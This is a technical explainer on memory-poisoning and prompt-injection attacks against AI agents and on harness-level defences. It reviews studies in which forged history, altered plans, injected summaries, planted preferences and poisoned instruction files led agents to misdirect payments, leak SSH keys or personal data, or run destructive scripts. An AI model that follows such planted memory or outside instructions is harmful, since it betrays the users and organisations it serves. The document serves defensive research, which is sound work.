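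Random suffixes work only in formats with named fields or identifiers, which is a good reason to prefer JSON to prose for action records. The harness should add the suffix when it copies a record into the context, not when it stores the record. It can then use a new suffix in every session, so an attacker can't reuse one learned from an earlier session. This matters for an assistant that can send email, because someone might persuade it to quote a record in a reply and so reveal the suffix.

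### Limits of the evidence

Choi and colleagues tested tool results that an agent read during a single task, not forged records saved to long-term memory and retrieved in a later session. A retrieved record also reaches the model as text, so the same confusion seems likely, but the success rate could be quite different. For example, a memory search might return the forged record without the genuine ones around it, or the harness might have replaced it with a summary. The agent tests also used only one model, so the exact ranking of the defences may not apply to others.

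The models tested date from 2025, and later ones may be better at recognising structure. But Choi's blog post about the web attack, *Agent Data Injection*, reports that the attack still works on the latest models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The post gives no success rate.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have confirmed that the attack is valid, according to The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026). In July 2026, Choi told the site that the researchers had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned". No one had publicly reported the attack being used outside research.

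The researchers are releasing their tests and attack code, which should make replication easier. But in early September 2026, Promptfoo's database of AI vulnerabilities still listed the findings as not independently verified. The experiments on counterfeit histories and changed arguments support parts of the account, but neither repeats the central test of whether a model treats escaped delimiters as real ones.

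## Attacks through the memory an agent can write

Even if the company perfectly protects the invoice rule and the address list, the assistant can still leak invoices. At every step, the model also reads the current plan, the history, any summaries, the saved notes and the employee's preferences. Hostile text in any of these can steer the assistant without changing the rule.

### Two routes into stored memory

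An attacker can plant hostile text in an agent's memory by changing the storage directly or by getting the agent to save the text. Patlan and colleagues tried both on ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency. ElizaOS kept the entire conversation history of every user, session and app in one external database and copied parts of that history into later contexts.

For the direct route, they added an instruction to the database of an agent that handles token transfers, to replace the recipient's address in all future transfers. When a user asked for an ordinary transfer on a test network, the agent sent the tokens to the attacker's address. This route requires access to the database, but many ElizaOS bots use online storage, and companies do leave databases open. In their work on web agents, Patlan and colleagues cite a publicly accessible database at the AI company DeepSeek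 that exposed chat histories and access tokens.

The indirect route needs only a chat account. The researchers, playing the attacker, sent an ElizaOS bot a message on the chat service Discord. The message contained a fake past exchange, formatted like ElizaOS's stored history, and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The bot answered only the question, but it saved the whole message. Later, another user asked the bot on X to transfer cryptocurrency. ElizaOS retrieved the fake exchange with the rest of the history, and the bot sent the money to the attacker's address, again on a test network.

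In this attack, an agent saved a forged record and read it in a later session, a case Choi and colleagues didn't test. But the record also contained instructions, so the attack doesn't show how well forged data works alone. The attack spread from one user to another because they all shared one history. A separate partition for each user would have confined it to the attacker's own conversations.

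A record of real actions can also help an attacker. In ElizaOS, wrapping replies from X in data tags and telling the model not to trust them stopped a simple request for money. But if the bot's owner had recently made a real transfer through another channel, no prompt-based defence on X blocked the malicious request. In the email example, an accurate record of sending Dana the March invoice could make a stranger's request for the next one seem routine.

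Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark of cryptocurrency tasks to compare hostile text in memory with hostile text in tool outputs, and put the same core instructions in each place. They tested four models from 2024 and early 2025. Against the strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, instructions in tool outputs almost never worked, but instructions in memory worked 55.1% of the time. The comparison isn't quite even, because the tool-output version had a pushy introduction from AgentDojo that newer models may have learned to recognise, while the memory version had a neutral one.

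Training helped more than prompts did. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on about 2,200 cryptocurrency requests with hostile memories added, along with 3,000 ordinary tasks. On simple one-step tasks, the success rate of memory attacks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and utility rose slightly. But these attacks were fixed, and adaptive ones might succeed much more often.

### Altered plans

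A web agent that starts each session afresh has less history to poison, but it still needs to remember what it is doing. Patlan and colleagues tested two open-source agents. Browser-use chooses one step at a time, based on the user's goal and its stored record of the task. Agent-E has a planner that writes a list of subtasks and a second agent that carries them out in the browser. Both relied mainly on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the exact rates are out of date.

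The attacker could access only the stored context, meaning the plan in Agent-E and the task memory in Browser-use. It couldn't change the user's request, the system prompt, the agent's code or the web pages. In 45 web tasks, the attacker tried to make the agent send the user's name, date of birth and address to an outside site.

Without defences, prompt injections in web pages and alterations to stored context both succeeded more than 80% of the time. The researchers then put web content in data tags and added safety instructions to the system prompt, which made prompt injections succeed far less often, even when hostile text appeared in every retrieval. But a single altered plan still succeeded 46% of the time on Agent-E, and altered memory succeeded up to 63% of the time on Browser-use. The tags marked only outside content, so they did not mark the agent's altered plan as untrusted.

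The attacks worked best when the added steps followed naturally from the user's task. For a recipe search, the altered plan might have the agent look for restaurants that serve the dish, look up the user's address to find the nearest one, and send the address to the attacker. On Browser-use, steps like these succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 31% for steps that only shared the task's topic and 19% for unrelated ones. Agent-E's planner compared each step with the user's request and usually rejected unrelated steps, but about half of the attacks with connected steps still succeeded. These results give some support for giving the email assistant an unedited copy of the employee's request along with the plan, but they also show that comparing the two can miss many attacks.

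The type of task mattered even more. In a separate test of Agent-E, the researchers ran 15 examples of each type five times. When the altered plan specified an opinion, the agent repeated it 94.7% of the time. One plan led it to name a pop song as the most influential technology product. When the plan specified a false answer to a factual question, such as which country has the largest population, the attack succeeded only 18.7% of the time. An agent that can look up the answer can check its plan against it, but the email assistant may have nothing comparable to check when someone asks it to recommend a supplier.

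These rates apply once an attacker can write to the plan. A harness that keeps the plan in its own storage and checks every write would deny the attacker that access. The remaining risk is that the agent itself adds a hostile step after reading a web page or an email. The experiment didn't measure how often that happens.

### A summary among the system instructions

A summariser can save hostile text even if the agent ignores it during the conversation. In October 2025, Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* demonstrated this on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. Unit 42 is the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products against such attacks. The group built a travel assistant that could book trips and read websites, and gave each user a separate memory.

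At the end of a session, Bedrock has a model summarise the conversation in XML. The prompt puts the whole conversation, including the text of any web page the assistant has read, between a pair of tags. The attacker's page contained a forged closing tag, then instructions for the summariser, then a forged opening tag. The instructions therefore appeared to be outside the conversation, among the rules for writing summaries, and the model copied them into the summary under an invented topic heading.

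The user saw only an answer to a question about national parks, so nothing seemed wrong. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, Bedrock inserted the saved summary into the new session's system instructions, as it does by default. The assistant made the booking and sent its details to the attacker's server by hiding them in a web address it requested.

The attacker never edited the developer's instructions, so an access check on them would not have detected the attack. The harness moved text from the writable part into a position where the model gives it the most weight. Developers can avoid this by following the providers' advice on where to put remembered material. The harness should also escape the tags in the web page before it builds the summarising prompt.

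The summary was well-formed XML, so checking the syntax wouldn't have helped either. Bedrock's default prompt requires two topics, the user's goals and the assistant's actions, but allows others. If the harness had accepted only those two, it would have dropped the invented topic. An attacker could get around this by getting the instructions listed under the user's goals.

Unit 42 used Bedrock's default prompts and left Guardrails, Bedrock's optional filter, turned off. It reports one successful demonstration and no success rate. Amazon replied that Guardrails provides effective protection when set to look for prompt attacks. Unit 42 agrees that Amazon's built-in protections can mitigate this attack, but it published no test of them.

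### Preferences that redirect tool choice

A stored preference can change which tool an agent uses. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested agents with safe and risky versions of 36 ordinary tools in two popular frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex. An ordinary-looking conversation first left a preference for the risky version in the agent's memory. The researchers then cleared the conversation and gave the agent a new task. GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the risky tool in 97.2% to 100% of tests. They never chose it when the stored preference was harmless or there was none.

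Attacks that used preferences about the order of steps were less effective but still worked 52.8% to 69.4% of the time. For example, they could make an agent transfer money before running the required audit. A list of approved tools wouldn't catch that, because every tool in the sequence may be on the list.

The default system prompt told the agents to give stored preferences priority. When the researchers removed that sentence in LangChain, the agents still chose the risky tool at least 94.4% of the time. Adding 100 harmless memories made little difference. Correcting the agent in conversation helped only briefly, because the preference was still in memory and the agent returned to the risky tool on later tasks, so someone has to delete the entry to end the attack.

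A summariser between the conversation and the memory reduced the attacks. Only 61.1% to 63.9% of the hostile preferences remained in the summary, but all of those redirected the agent.

Xu and colleagues also tested a version of divided memory. They kept the developer's rules in one store and the user's preferences in another, and the harness retrieved from both. In a further version, the system prompt also told the model that the rules could not change and overrode any preference that conflicted with them. The table gives the share of tests in which the agent chose the risky tool:

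| Framework and model | One store | Two stores | Two stores and a priority instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, GPT-5 mini | 100% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| LangChain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 50.0% | 2.8% |
| LangChain, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 63.9% |
| LlamaIndex, GPT-5 mini | 97.2% | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| LlamaIndex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 94.4% | 58.3% |
| LlamaIndex, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |

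Keeping rules and preferences in separate stores did little on its own, because the model still read the hostile preference alongside the rule. The priority instruction helped a lot in some cases, but its effect was hard to predict. With the same instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the risky tool 2.8% of the time in one framework and 58.3% in the other. When the defence failed, the model had usually received both the rule and the preference but treated a strongly worded preference as a rule.

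The harness can do better by enforcing the rule itself. It can block any call to the risky tool and any transfer that has no audit in the harness's own log.

An attacker can also write the memory as a technical fact, incident report or company policy instead of a preference, as Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did in *MemMorph*. Their records didn't tell the agent which tool to choose, but they made a dangerous tool look sensible, such as one that shuts down a server when the agent should first have found out what was wrong with it. With three such records among 300 harmless ones, the attack succeeded up to 85.9% of the time in tests on ten models.

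Each of these records began with an ordinary description and a label such as "lesson learned", because summarising models tend to keep text that follows such labels. The researchers then adjusted the wording until a memory search for the target task was likely to find the record, and tested its effect on a copy of the agent running a small Llama model. This method assumes that the attacker knows how the memory system rewrites its entries, which is realistic for open-source systems but less so for private ones.

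The method may also work despite training such as SecPO, because Zhang and colleagues supply false facts, which a model trained this way can still use.

### Hostile rules in instruction files

People can put hostile text into an instruction file without realising it. Developers share CLAUDE.md files and similar configurations in public repositories, and anyone who copies one adopts every rule in it. Making the file read-only afterwards would also protect any hostile rules in it.

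Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, tested how agents behave when such a rule is already there. They ran Claude Code and Codex in a workspace they built for a fictional software engineer. In early attempts, outside content rarely made the agents overwrite their memory files. The researchers give no rates, but the result is encouraging because the workspace's rules told the agent to save anything useful without asking.

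They therefore planted three rules themselves. One, in the instruction file that loads automatically, told the agent to add code that prints the user's private SSH key (a login credential) to new Python files. Another, in a file of coding preferences, required an old version of a software package with known security flaws. The last, in a file of general behaviour, told it to recommend a particular credit card in answer to any question about money. The agent then got an ordinary task, ten times for each combination:

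| Agent and model | Printed the SSH key | Installed the old package | Recommended the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The stronger models never printed the key, but they usually installed the package, which looked like normal project setup. GPT-5.2's 0% for the package is misleading because in one example it copied the requirement into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace, and told the user to carry out the installation. With ten runs per cell, the rates could also vary a lot by chance. When the researchers repeated the first session with Haiku and the SSH rule as part of a longer test, the rate was 60%, not 80%.

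In that longer test, the agent did the task, then an unrelated harmless one, then another like the first, each in a new session. Haiku's rate for printing the key rose from 60% to 100%. It had written the code into a file in the first session, and when it found that file later, it apparently took the code to be an accepted part of the project. So the work an agent leaves behind can also influence its later actions, and no format for action records covers that work. Package installations by Haiku and GPT-5.5 fell from 80% to 10%, at least in Haiku's case because the package was already installed.

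Models that refused to follow a rule did not always remove it. In every run, Opus refused to print the key but left the rule in the file. It also recognised the credit card rule as an injection and asked the user whether to delete it. GPT-5.2 removed the SSH rule in all ten runs and GPT-5.5 in eight, and both wrote new rules against code that exposes secrets. A rule that Opus ignores can still do harm if the user switches to a cheaper model for the next session.

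This complicates the case for making instruction files read-only. Read-only files would have stopped GPT-5.2 from copying a dangerous requirement into a more trusted file, but they would also have prevented the useful deletions. When a file is protected, the best thing for an agent to do is probably to ask, as Opus did about the credit card rule, as long as somebody answers. Gadgil and colleagues recommend explicit review for changes to high-impact files.

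### Telling an agent to guard its own files

The best-known test of protected instruction files used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) divided its stored files into three groups: capability (installed skills and their scripts), identity (the agent's persona, its operating rules and the owner's profile) and knowledge (what it has learned). They connected a live copy to Gmail and to a test account at the payment company Stripe, then tried to make it do 12 harmful things, such as issuing refunds or emailing a passport scan. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

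With clean files, the success rate of the harmful requests ranged from 10.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 36.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Poisoning any one group of files raised the average across four models from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%. In one attack, a false entry in the knowledge file described a habit of making refunds. When a later message asked for the usual refunds, the agent issued them in bulk. Without the entry, it had asked for confirmation first.

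Operating rules reduced attacks through poisoned knowledge but didn't prevent them. In a test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers added rules to AGENTS.md telling the agent to confirm before acting on outside systems and to take extra care with anything irreversible. The attacks' success rate fell from 89.2% to 55.0%, and in the attacks that succeeded, the agent broke a rule that was still intact.

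They then tested what they call file protection. The abstract says it blocks 97% of malicious injections but also prevents legitimate updates. The full results are as follows:

| Model | Hostile writes, no protection | Hostile writes, protected | Legitimate writes, protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% | 16.8% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.9% |
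| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |

Without protection, every legitimate write succeeded. The 97% figure matches the best case, GPT-5.4. On average, protection reduced hostile writes from 87.0% to 5.0%, a drop of about 94%, and reduced legitimate writes by about the same proportion. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to learn fundamentally conflicts with its safety.

But their protection was a paragraph in AGENTS.md, one of the files it was supposed to protect. The paragraph told the agent to show the owner any lasting change and wait for approval before writing. Because this was an instruction and not an access check, the harness would still have carried out any write the model requested, which is how Claude Sonnet 4.5 could make 16.8% of the hostile changes.

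The loss of legitimate updates is also less serious than it looks, because the figures count only completed writes. The agent had instructions to stop and ask, so an update waiting for the owner's approval counts the same as one the agent refused. The researchers report no test in which the owner then said yes. The figures may mostly measure how often the owner would have to answer a question, which was for at least 87% of legitimate updates. That is a burden, but a much smaller one than having an agent that can't learn.

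The agent also had little chance of telling the hostile requests from the legitimate ones, because both arrived as chat messages with the same structure. An agent should normally save a contact when its owner asks. This probably explains much of the difference from *Bad Memory*, where hostile text came from outside content and rarely got into the files. For the email assistant, a stranger's message would come with an `outside_email` label, which the harness could use to treat the resulting note differently from one the employee had asked for. The OpenClaw test doesn't show how well that would work.

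File protection did not stop attacks through skills, because the owner installs them. Attacks in a skill's written description succeeded between 3.3% of the time (Claude Opus 4.6) and 75.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5). Attacks in a script that came with the skill succeeded 77.1% of the time with GPT-5.4 and at least 98.6% with the other three models. Most models ran the script without reading it. One script looked up the user's internet address, as described, but also deleted the agent's whole workspace in the background.

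The email assistant's approved procedures carry the same risk if they include scripts. An administrator who reads only the description of a new procedure could approve a hostile script. The administrator needs to review the code too, and the harness should run it in a sandbox that can't reach the invoices or the mail server unless the procedure needs them.

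## Checking what enters memory and what is read back

Suppose the stranger's email claims that the accounts department has a new address, and the assistant wants to save this as a note. The `write` function would allow it, but the company can still avoid losing an invoice if some other control stops the note at one of these steps:

| Step | What happens | A control that acts here | What the control can't detect |
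|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The assistant reads the email and writes the note | A separate agent reads the email and returns a few fields | A false value in one of the fields |
| Check | The harness decides whether to save the note | A scanner looks for hostile text | A false claim in ordinary wording |
| Storage | The note stays in the database | A signature and a provenance label | Whether the claim was true when the assistant saved it |
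| Retrieval | A later session brings the note back | The harness removes the recall tool | The same claim somewhere else, such as the original email |
| Use | The assistant sends an invoice | The harness blocks sending after the agent has read outside text | Harm that involves no sending, such as a wrong answer |

### Reading outside text in a separate context

The earliest control keeps untrusted text away from the agent that makes decisions and writes notes. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, built a system that does this for every tool result. They first measured how much an attacker gains when hostile text stays in the history. In AgentDojo tasks that took four tool calls, injections succeeded 60.53% of the time when the hostile text arrived in the first result, 15.38% in the second and 5.88% in the third. Different tasks probably expose the agent at different points, so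 the comparison isn't controlled, but the difference is large.

In AgentSys, the main agent must specify a schema of named fields and types for the result whenever it calls a tool. To open Dana's email, for example, it might ask for a sender and a requested document. It chooses these fields before it sees the result, so the email can't influence the choice.

The harness runs the tool and gives the raw result to a new worker agent. The worker also gets the schema and a list of earlier tool calls, but not the user's request or the main agent's history. It fills in the schema's fields and returns them as a JSON object. The harness parses the object, adds it to the main agent's context and discards the worker's context. An action record would then contain this object in its `result` field, not the whole email. If the worker can't produce a valid object, the main agent gets a fixed error instead.

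A worker sometimes needs to call tools itself, for example to open an attachment. If a call could change something, for example by sending or deleting a file, a validator has to approve it. The validator is another language model, which receives the user's request and the list of calls but none of the tools' output. If the validator rejects the call, a sanitiser model removes from the raw result anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker starts again. After a set number of retries, the worker returns an error.

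The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, so the differences between versions matter more than the exact rates:

| Version, on AgentDojo | Attack success | Utility under attack | Utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.66% | 48.27% | 63.54% |
| Isolation alone | 2.19% | 52.61% | 56.10% |
| Isolation and validator | 1.54% | 52.53% | 57.66% |
| Isolation, with every result sanitised | 0.18% | 53.16% | 50.85% |
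| Validator and sanitiser, no isolation | 8.62% | 50.19% | 62.49% |
| Full system | 0.78% | 52.87% | 64.36% |

Isolation provided most of the protection, but on its own it lowered utility by about seven points when there were no attacks. It isn't clear why. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the sanitiser's help in recovering from contaminated results, but these runs had none. They also say that the full system slightly improves utility over no defence. The gain is less than one of the benchmark's 97 user tasks, so it's safer to say that utility didn't fall.

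On ASB, another benchmark for attacks on agents, the full system's attack success rate was 4.25%. Among the other defences tested on AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped every attack but had only 29.97% utility, while Progent had 63.42% utility but let 7.17% of attacks through. AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent because every tool call needs a worker.

The barrier between worker and main agent is weaker than the abstract suggests. The harness checks only that the worker returned a JSON object that parses, although the abstract calls the returned values "schema-validated". The schema guides the worker's output but is not enforced. One of the researchers' adaptive attacks exploited this by telling the worker to add an extra field containing hostile text, which raised the success rate to 1.43%. An automated attack that revised its text after each failure reached 2.06%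 overall and 6.94% on banking tasks. These rates are still low, but two attack methods are a much lighter test than the one that broke Spotlighting.

A developer could close that gap by rejecting objects with extra or missing fields. But, as with action records, this check would still accept any wording in a text field and a false value in any field. If the main agent asks a worker which document the sender wants, the worker could return an instruction to the main agent instead. The validator checks only the workers' calls, so it wouldn't stop the main agent from following that instruction.

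Narrower types help, as with the reader that passes on only an invoice number and an entry in the company address list. But the main agent has to choose the schema before it knows what the email is about, so for a mailbox full of unread messages it may have to ask for a free-text summary.

### Telling the model what not to save

If the assistant reads the email itself, the developer can instruct it not to save claims from outside sources. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions on six models in *Hidden in Memory*. The attacker controlled a document, such as a news article or a legal filing, and tried to make the assistant save an invented memory about the user.

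The researchers tested four defences. Two were warnings in the system prompt, one plain and one optimised by a program that repeatedly tested and rewrote it. The third marked outside text with tags and a strict reminder, and the fourth combined this marking with the plain warning. The table covers memories meant to change the assistant's behaviour in conversation. Each cell gives the share of attempts in which the assistant saved the memory, first for the original attack and then for one tuned to the defence.

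| Model | No defence | Plain warning | Optimised warning | Marking | Marking and plain warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8 / 93.2% | 0 / 2.6% | 69.6 / 84.0% | 16.0 / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6 / 90.4% | 1.2 / 15.2% | 4.6 / 4.8% | 1.8 / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0 / 6.6% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0.2% |
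| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6 / 98.8% | 6.2 / 64.6% | 4.8 / 3.2% | 3.4 / 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4 / 96.6% | 0.4 / 25.2% | 78.8 / 67.4% | 68.2 / 56.4% |

(For DeepSeek's 25.2%, the paper's text gives 21.8%.)

The optimised warning was the best choice for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek but a poor one for Kimi, where the tuned attack succeeded ten times as often as the original. A developer who switches models would have to test the prompt again. The tuned attack was sometimes weaker than the original, and a real attacker would use whichever worked better.

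With either warning, the models could still save things when the user asked directly. That result doesn't show whether an assistant can still learn something useful from a document. If it follows a rule against saving memories from outside content, it also won't save a supplier's accurate note about new opening hours.

A bad memory is worth keeping out because later sessions are likely to use it. When a new task was related to the planted memory, a separate model that selected memories retrieved it 94% to 98% of the time in the tests with tools. An agent that received the memory did what the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of cases. For unrelated tasks, the model retrieved the memory only 13% to 18% of the time. Selecting memories by relevance therefore provides little protection, because the attacker writes the memory to be relevant to the tasks they target.

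The general policy on what to save also matters. Dash and colleagues ran the same kinds of attack on OpenClaw and HERMES, using the same model for both. HERMES has a much broader policy on what to remember. It also loads its memories into the system prompt of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves them only when the agent searches.

In the MPBench benchmark, attackers got their text into memory 66.67% of the time on HERMES and 34.25% on OpenClaw. For plausible false facts, the rates were 64.50% and 8.33%. The saved text then influenced a later session in 64.70% of cases on HERMES and 17.40% on OpenClaw. Multiplying the rates of saving and later influence for each kind of attack, then averaging the results, gives an overall success rate of about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw. A cautious agent presumably also loses more information it should have kept, but MPBench doesn't measure this.

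### Scanning for hostile text

A scanner can examine a document before the agent reads it, or a note before the harness saves it. Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt injection defences on MPBench. They divided the attacks into strong-signal ones, which contain explicit commands or other detectable patterns, and weak-signal ones, which look like ordinary facts or records of past work.

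| Defence | Strong-signal attacks detected | Weak-signal attacks detected | False alarms on harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |

PromptArmor, using a 70-billion-parameter model, did best but still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. The stranger's claim about a new address would be a weak-signal attack, since real departments change their addresses.

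Dash and colleagues then retrained or adapted three of the defences for memory poisoning, and concluded that this didn't meaningfully improve detection. That slightly understates the improvement in CommandSans, whose false alarms fell from 45.00% to 8.67% while its overall detection rate rose from 52.33% to 61.00%. PIGuard became much better at detecting weak-signal attacks (46.66%) and slightly worse at detecting strong-signal ones. PromptArmor's overall detection rate fell from 67.67% to 61.60%.

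Even a 1% false alarm rate can be a burden. If one document in 1,000 is hostile, PromptArmor at its original rates would raise about ten false alarms for every 0.7 attacks it catches. Someone would have to review every flagged document, or the assistant would lose the harmless ones.

Larger models may be better at detecting hostile text. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) used a fake compliance memo that told the agent to copy all outgoing email to an outside address. Judge models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters never flagged it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged it in all 50 trials and raised no false alarms on harmless compliance documents. But every trial used the same memo, and the larger models judged it outside a working agent. Pulipaka and colleagues also report promising results for a scanner that finds and removes hostile passages. With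 Gemma-4-26B, it scored above 0.96 at locating them.

A scanner has to make an extra model call for each document, and it needs access to the right text. Two of the filters Leong tested made no difference because they examined only the user's message, and the memo arrived through a document search.

### Signatures and provenance labels

Once the harness has saved the note, it can protect the text with an HMAC tag, as described earlier. If several agents share the memory, a digital signature works better. The harness signs each record with a private key k, and any agent can check the signature s with the matching public key K:

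$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_k(\text{record}), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}_K(\text{record}, s) = 1$$

An agent that has only the verification key K can't forge a signature. It could forge an HMAC tag, because HMAC uses the same key to create and check tags. The signed record should include the provenance label, the owner and the time as well as the text. Otherwise someone with access to the database could move a trusted label onto an untrusted note.

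A valid signature, like an HMAC tag, shows only that the record hasn't changed since the key holder signed it, not that the note is true. The label usefully identifies the claim as coming from an outside email, but an honest supplier's email would have the same label.

Leong mentions the MemLineage system, which attaches cryptographic provenance to each memory and records which earlier memories it came from. No attacks succeeded in a deterministic test of the mechanism, but Leong considers it an open question whether MemLineage would withstand adaptive attacks.

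A label also has to change what the agent does. In one of Leong's experiments, the harness added a prefix marking recalled text as unvalidated memory. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini each still followed the stored forwarding rule and sent the email to the attacker in all 50 runs. An explicit ban on acting on remembered forwarding rules stopped GPT-5.1 every time but never stopped GPT-4.1-mini.

A caution that the model writes into the memory may work better. Leong had GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 read the memo in one session and send a status email in a later one. When the stored memory was a plain instruction to forward mail, they leaked the email in 11 of 17 runs. When it contained a warning or a request for verification, they leaked it in none of 8. But the models chose the wording themselves, so the cautious notes may have come from runs in which the model was already suspicious.

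### Removing the recall tool

The harness can also stop the agent from reading its memories. Leong tested this on nine open models that had tools for document search, memory and email. In the first session, the user asked the agent to find compliance rules and save them, and the agent saved the rule in the fake memo. The harness then cleared the conversation. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a status email. The attack succeeded if the agent sent the email to the attacker.

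Each model did this 40 times with each defence:

| Defence | Attack success, nine models | Attack success, seven models with reproducible results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Either filter on the user's message | 88.9% | 100% |
| Either filter on retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
| Security rules in the system prompt (prompt hardening) | 77.8% | 100% |
| Recall tool removed | 11.1% | 0% |

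The 77.8% success rate with prompt hardening is an average of seven models at 100% and two at 0%. The seven followed the memo every time, despite a system prompt rule against emailing any address that the user hadn't given in the current session. QwQ-32B never sent the email, with or without the added rules. The slight overall improvement comes only from Qwen-3.5-122B, which went from 100% to 0%, and its undefended result didn't reproduce later. Leong ran the models at a setting that makes their output almost deterministic, so the 40 runs mostly repeat one result.

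Removing the recall tool reduced attack success to 0% for eight models but raised it from 0% to 100% for QwQ-32B. With its memory available, QwQ-32B had put the attacker's address in a draft and then declined to send it. Without the tool, it searched the document collection, found the original memo, worked out the rule again and sent the email. Leong suggests that the model may have given a company document more authority than a remembered note, but didn't test this.

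That result didn't reproduce after a restart, but the same route worked on three other models that Leong tested through a hosted service. With the recall tool removed, attacks succeeded 97.5% of the time on Mistral Large 3, 55% on GPT-OSS-120B and 32.5% on GLM-5. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.1 also took this route in 74.7% of runs, but in none once the harness removed the document search too. So if the email assistant can no longer read a bad note but can still search the inbox, it may find the stranger's original message.

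Oddly, keeping the recall tool but making it return nothing also stopped GPT-5.1 in all 210 runs. The model searched the documents only when the tool was missing. A bug affected what the agents saved in these runs, so developers should repeat the test before relying on the result.

It is hard to judge from this study how much removing recall makes an assistant less useful. All nine models still attempted the email when there was no attack, but that task didn't require memories. During attacks, Qwen-2.5-72B stopped without attempting the email in all 40 runs. An assistant without recall also couldn't use the employee's saved preferences, which defeats the purpose of saving them.

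Leong tried a more selective version that kept the recall tool but removed forwarding instructions and any email address that wasn't in the user's current message. Attack success fell from 100% to 0% on the three models with interpretable results. An attacker could probably get around this by spelling an address unusually, and the filter doesn't cover document searches. It would also remove correct addresses that the assistant had good reason to remember.

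Deleting a single bad memory may not remove all the hostile material, because four of the nine models usually saved it under more than one name. For example, deleting the forwarding rule could leave the attacker's address behind.

### Rules that don't depend on the wording

Scanners and warnings depend on a model recognising something suspicious. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) instead tested rules that the harness can apply to an email assistant's memory. In the attack, an email plants a memory that stays inactive until the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as tax. The assistant then emails the attacker what the user said. Without defences, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85% on GPT-5-mini, and the planted memory could still work after 100 harmless sessions.

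Three of the rules limit what the harness saves:

| Rule | What the agent loses | How an attack could still work |
|---|---|---|
| Save only the user's own messages | Plans and answers that the assistant produced | The user repeats a false claim from an email |
| Save nothing after the agent has read the inbox | Everything it learns in that session from then on | An earlier bad memory is still there |
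| Limit each memory to 80 characters | The end of any longer note | The attacker writes something short |

If the model saves notes by calling a tool, as in our email assistant, the harness can't reliably apply the first rule, because the model may put the stranger's words in the call. The second rule would also suit the assistant badly, since it reads the inbox in almost every session. The length limit is easy to apply, but the false note about the accounts department would fit in 80 characters.

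The fourth rule lets the agent save outside text but limits what it can do after reading it. The harness marks a session as tainted when the agent reads the inbox or recalls a tainted memory:

```
def after_tool_call(session, tool):
    if tool in READS_OUTSIDE_TEXT:
        session.tainted = True

def save(session, note):
    note.tainted = session.tainted     # set by the harness, not the model
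    storage.add(note)

def recall(session, query):
    notes = storage.search(query)
    if any(note.tainted for note in notes):
        session.tainted = True
    return notes

def before_send(session):
    if session.tainted:
        return refuse("this session has read outside text")
```

A planted memory can leak data only by entering the session, and the harness blocks sending as soon as it does, however persuasive the memory is. Piet and colleagues proved this for their model of the system, and no attacks succeeded in their tests. The proof depends on the harness having a complete list of the tools that can read outside text or send something out. If a developer forgets that the calendar tool can email invitations, an attacker can use those invitations to leak data.

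The four rules reduced attack success to between 0% and 5% in most configurations. Each figure seems to come from about 20 test cases, so 5% would be one successful attack, and 0 in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The small sample matters less for the fourth rule because of the proof.

But this rule would stop the assistant from doing most of its job. It has to read Dana's email to know that she wants the March invoice, and after that it couldn't send her anything without the employee's help. The problem would also grow over time, because most of the assistant's notes would come from sessions in which it had read mail, and recalling almost any of them would taint a new session.

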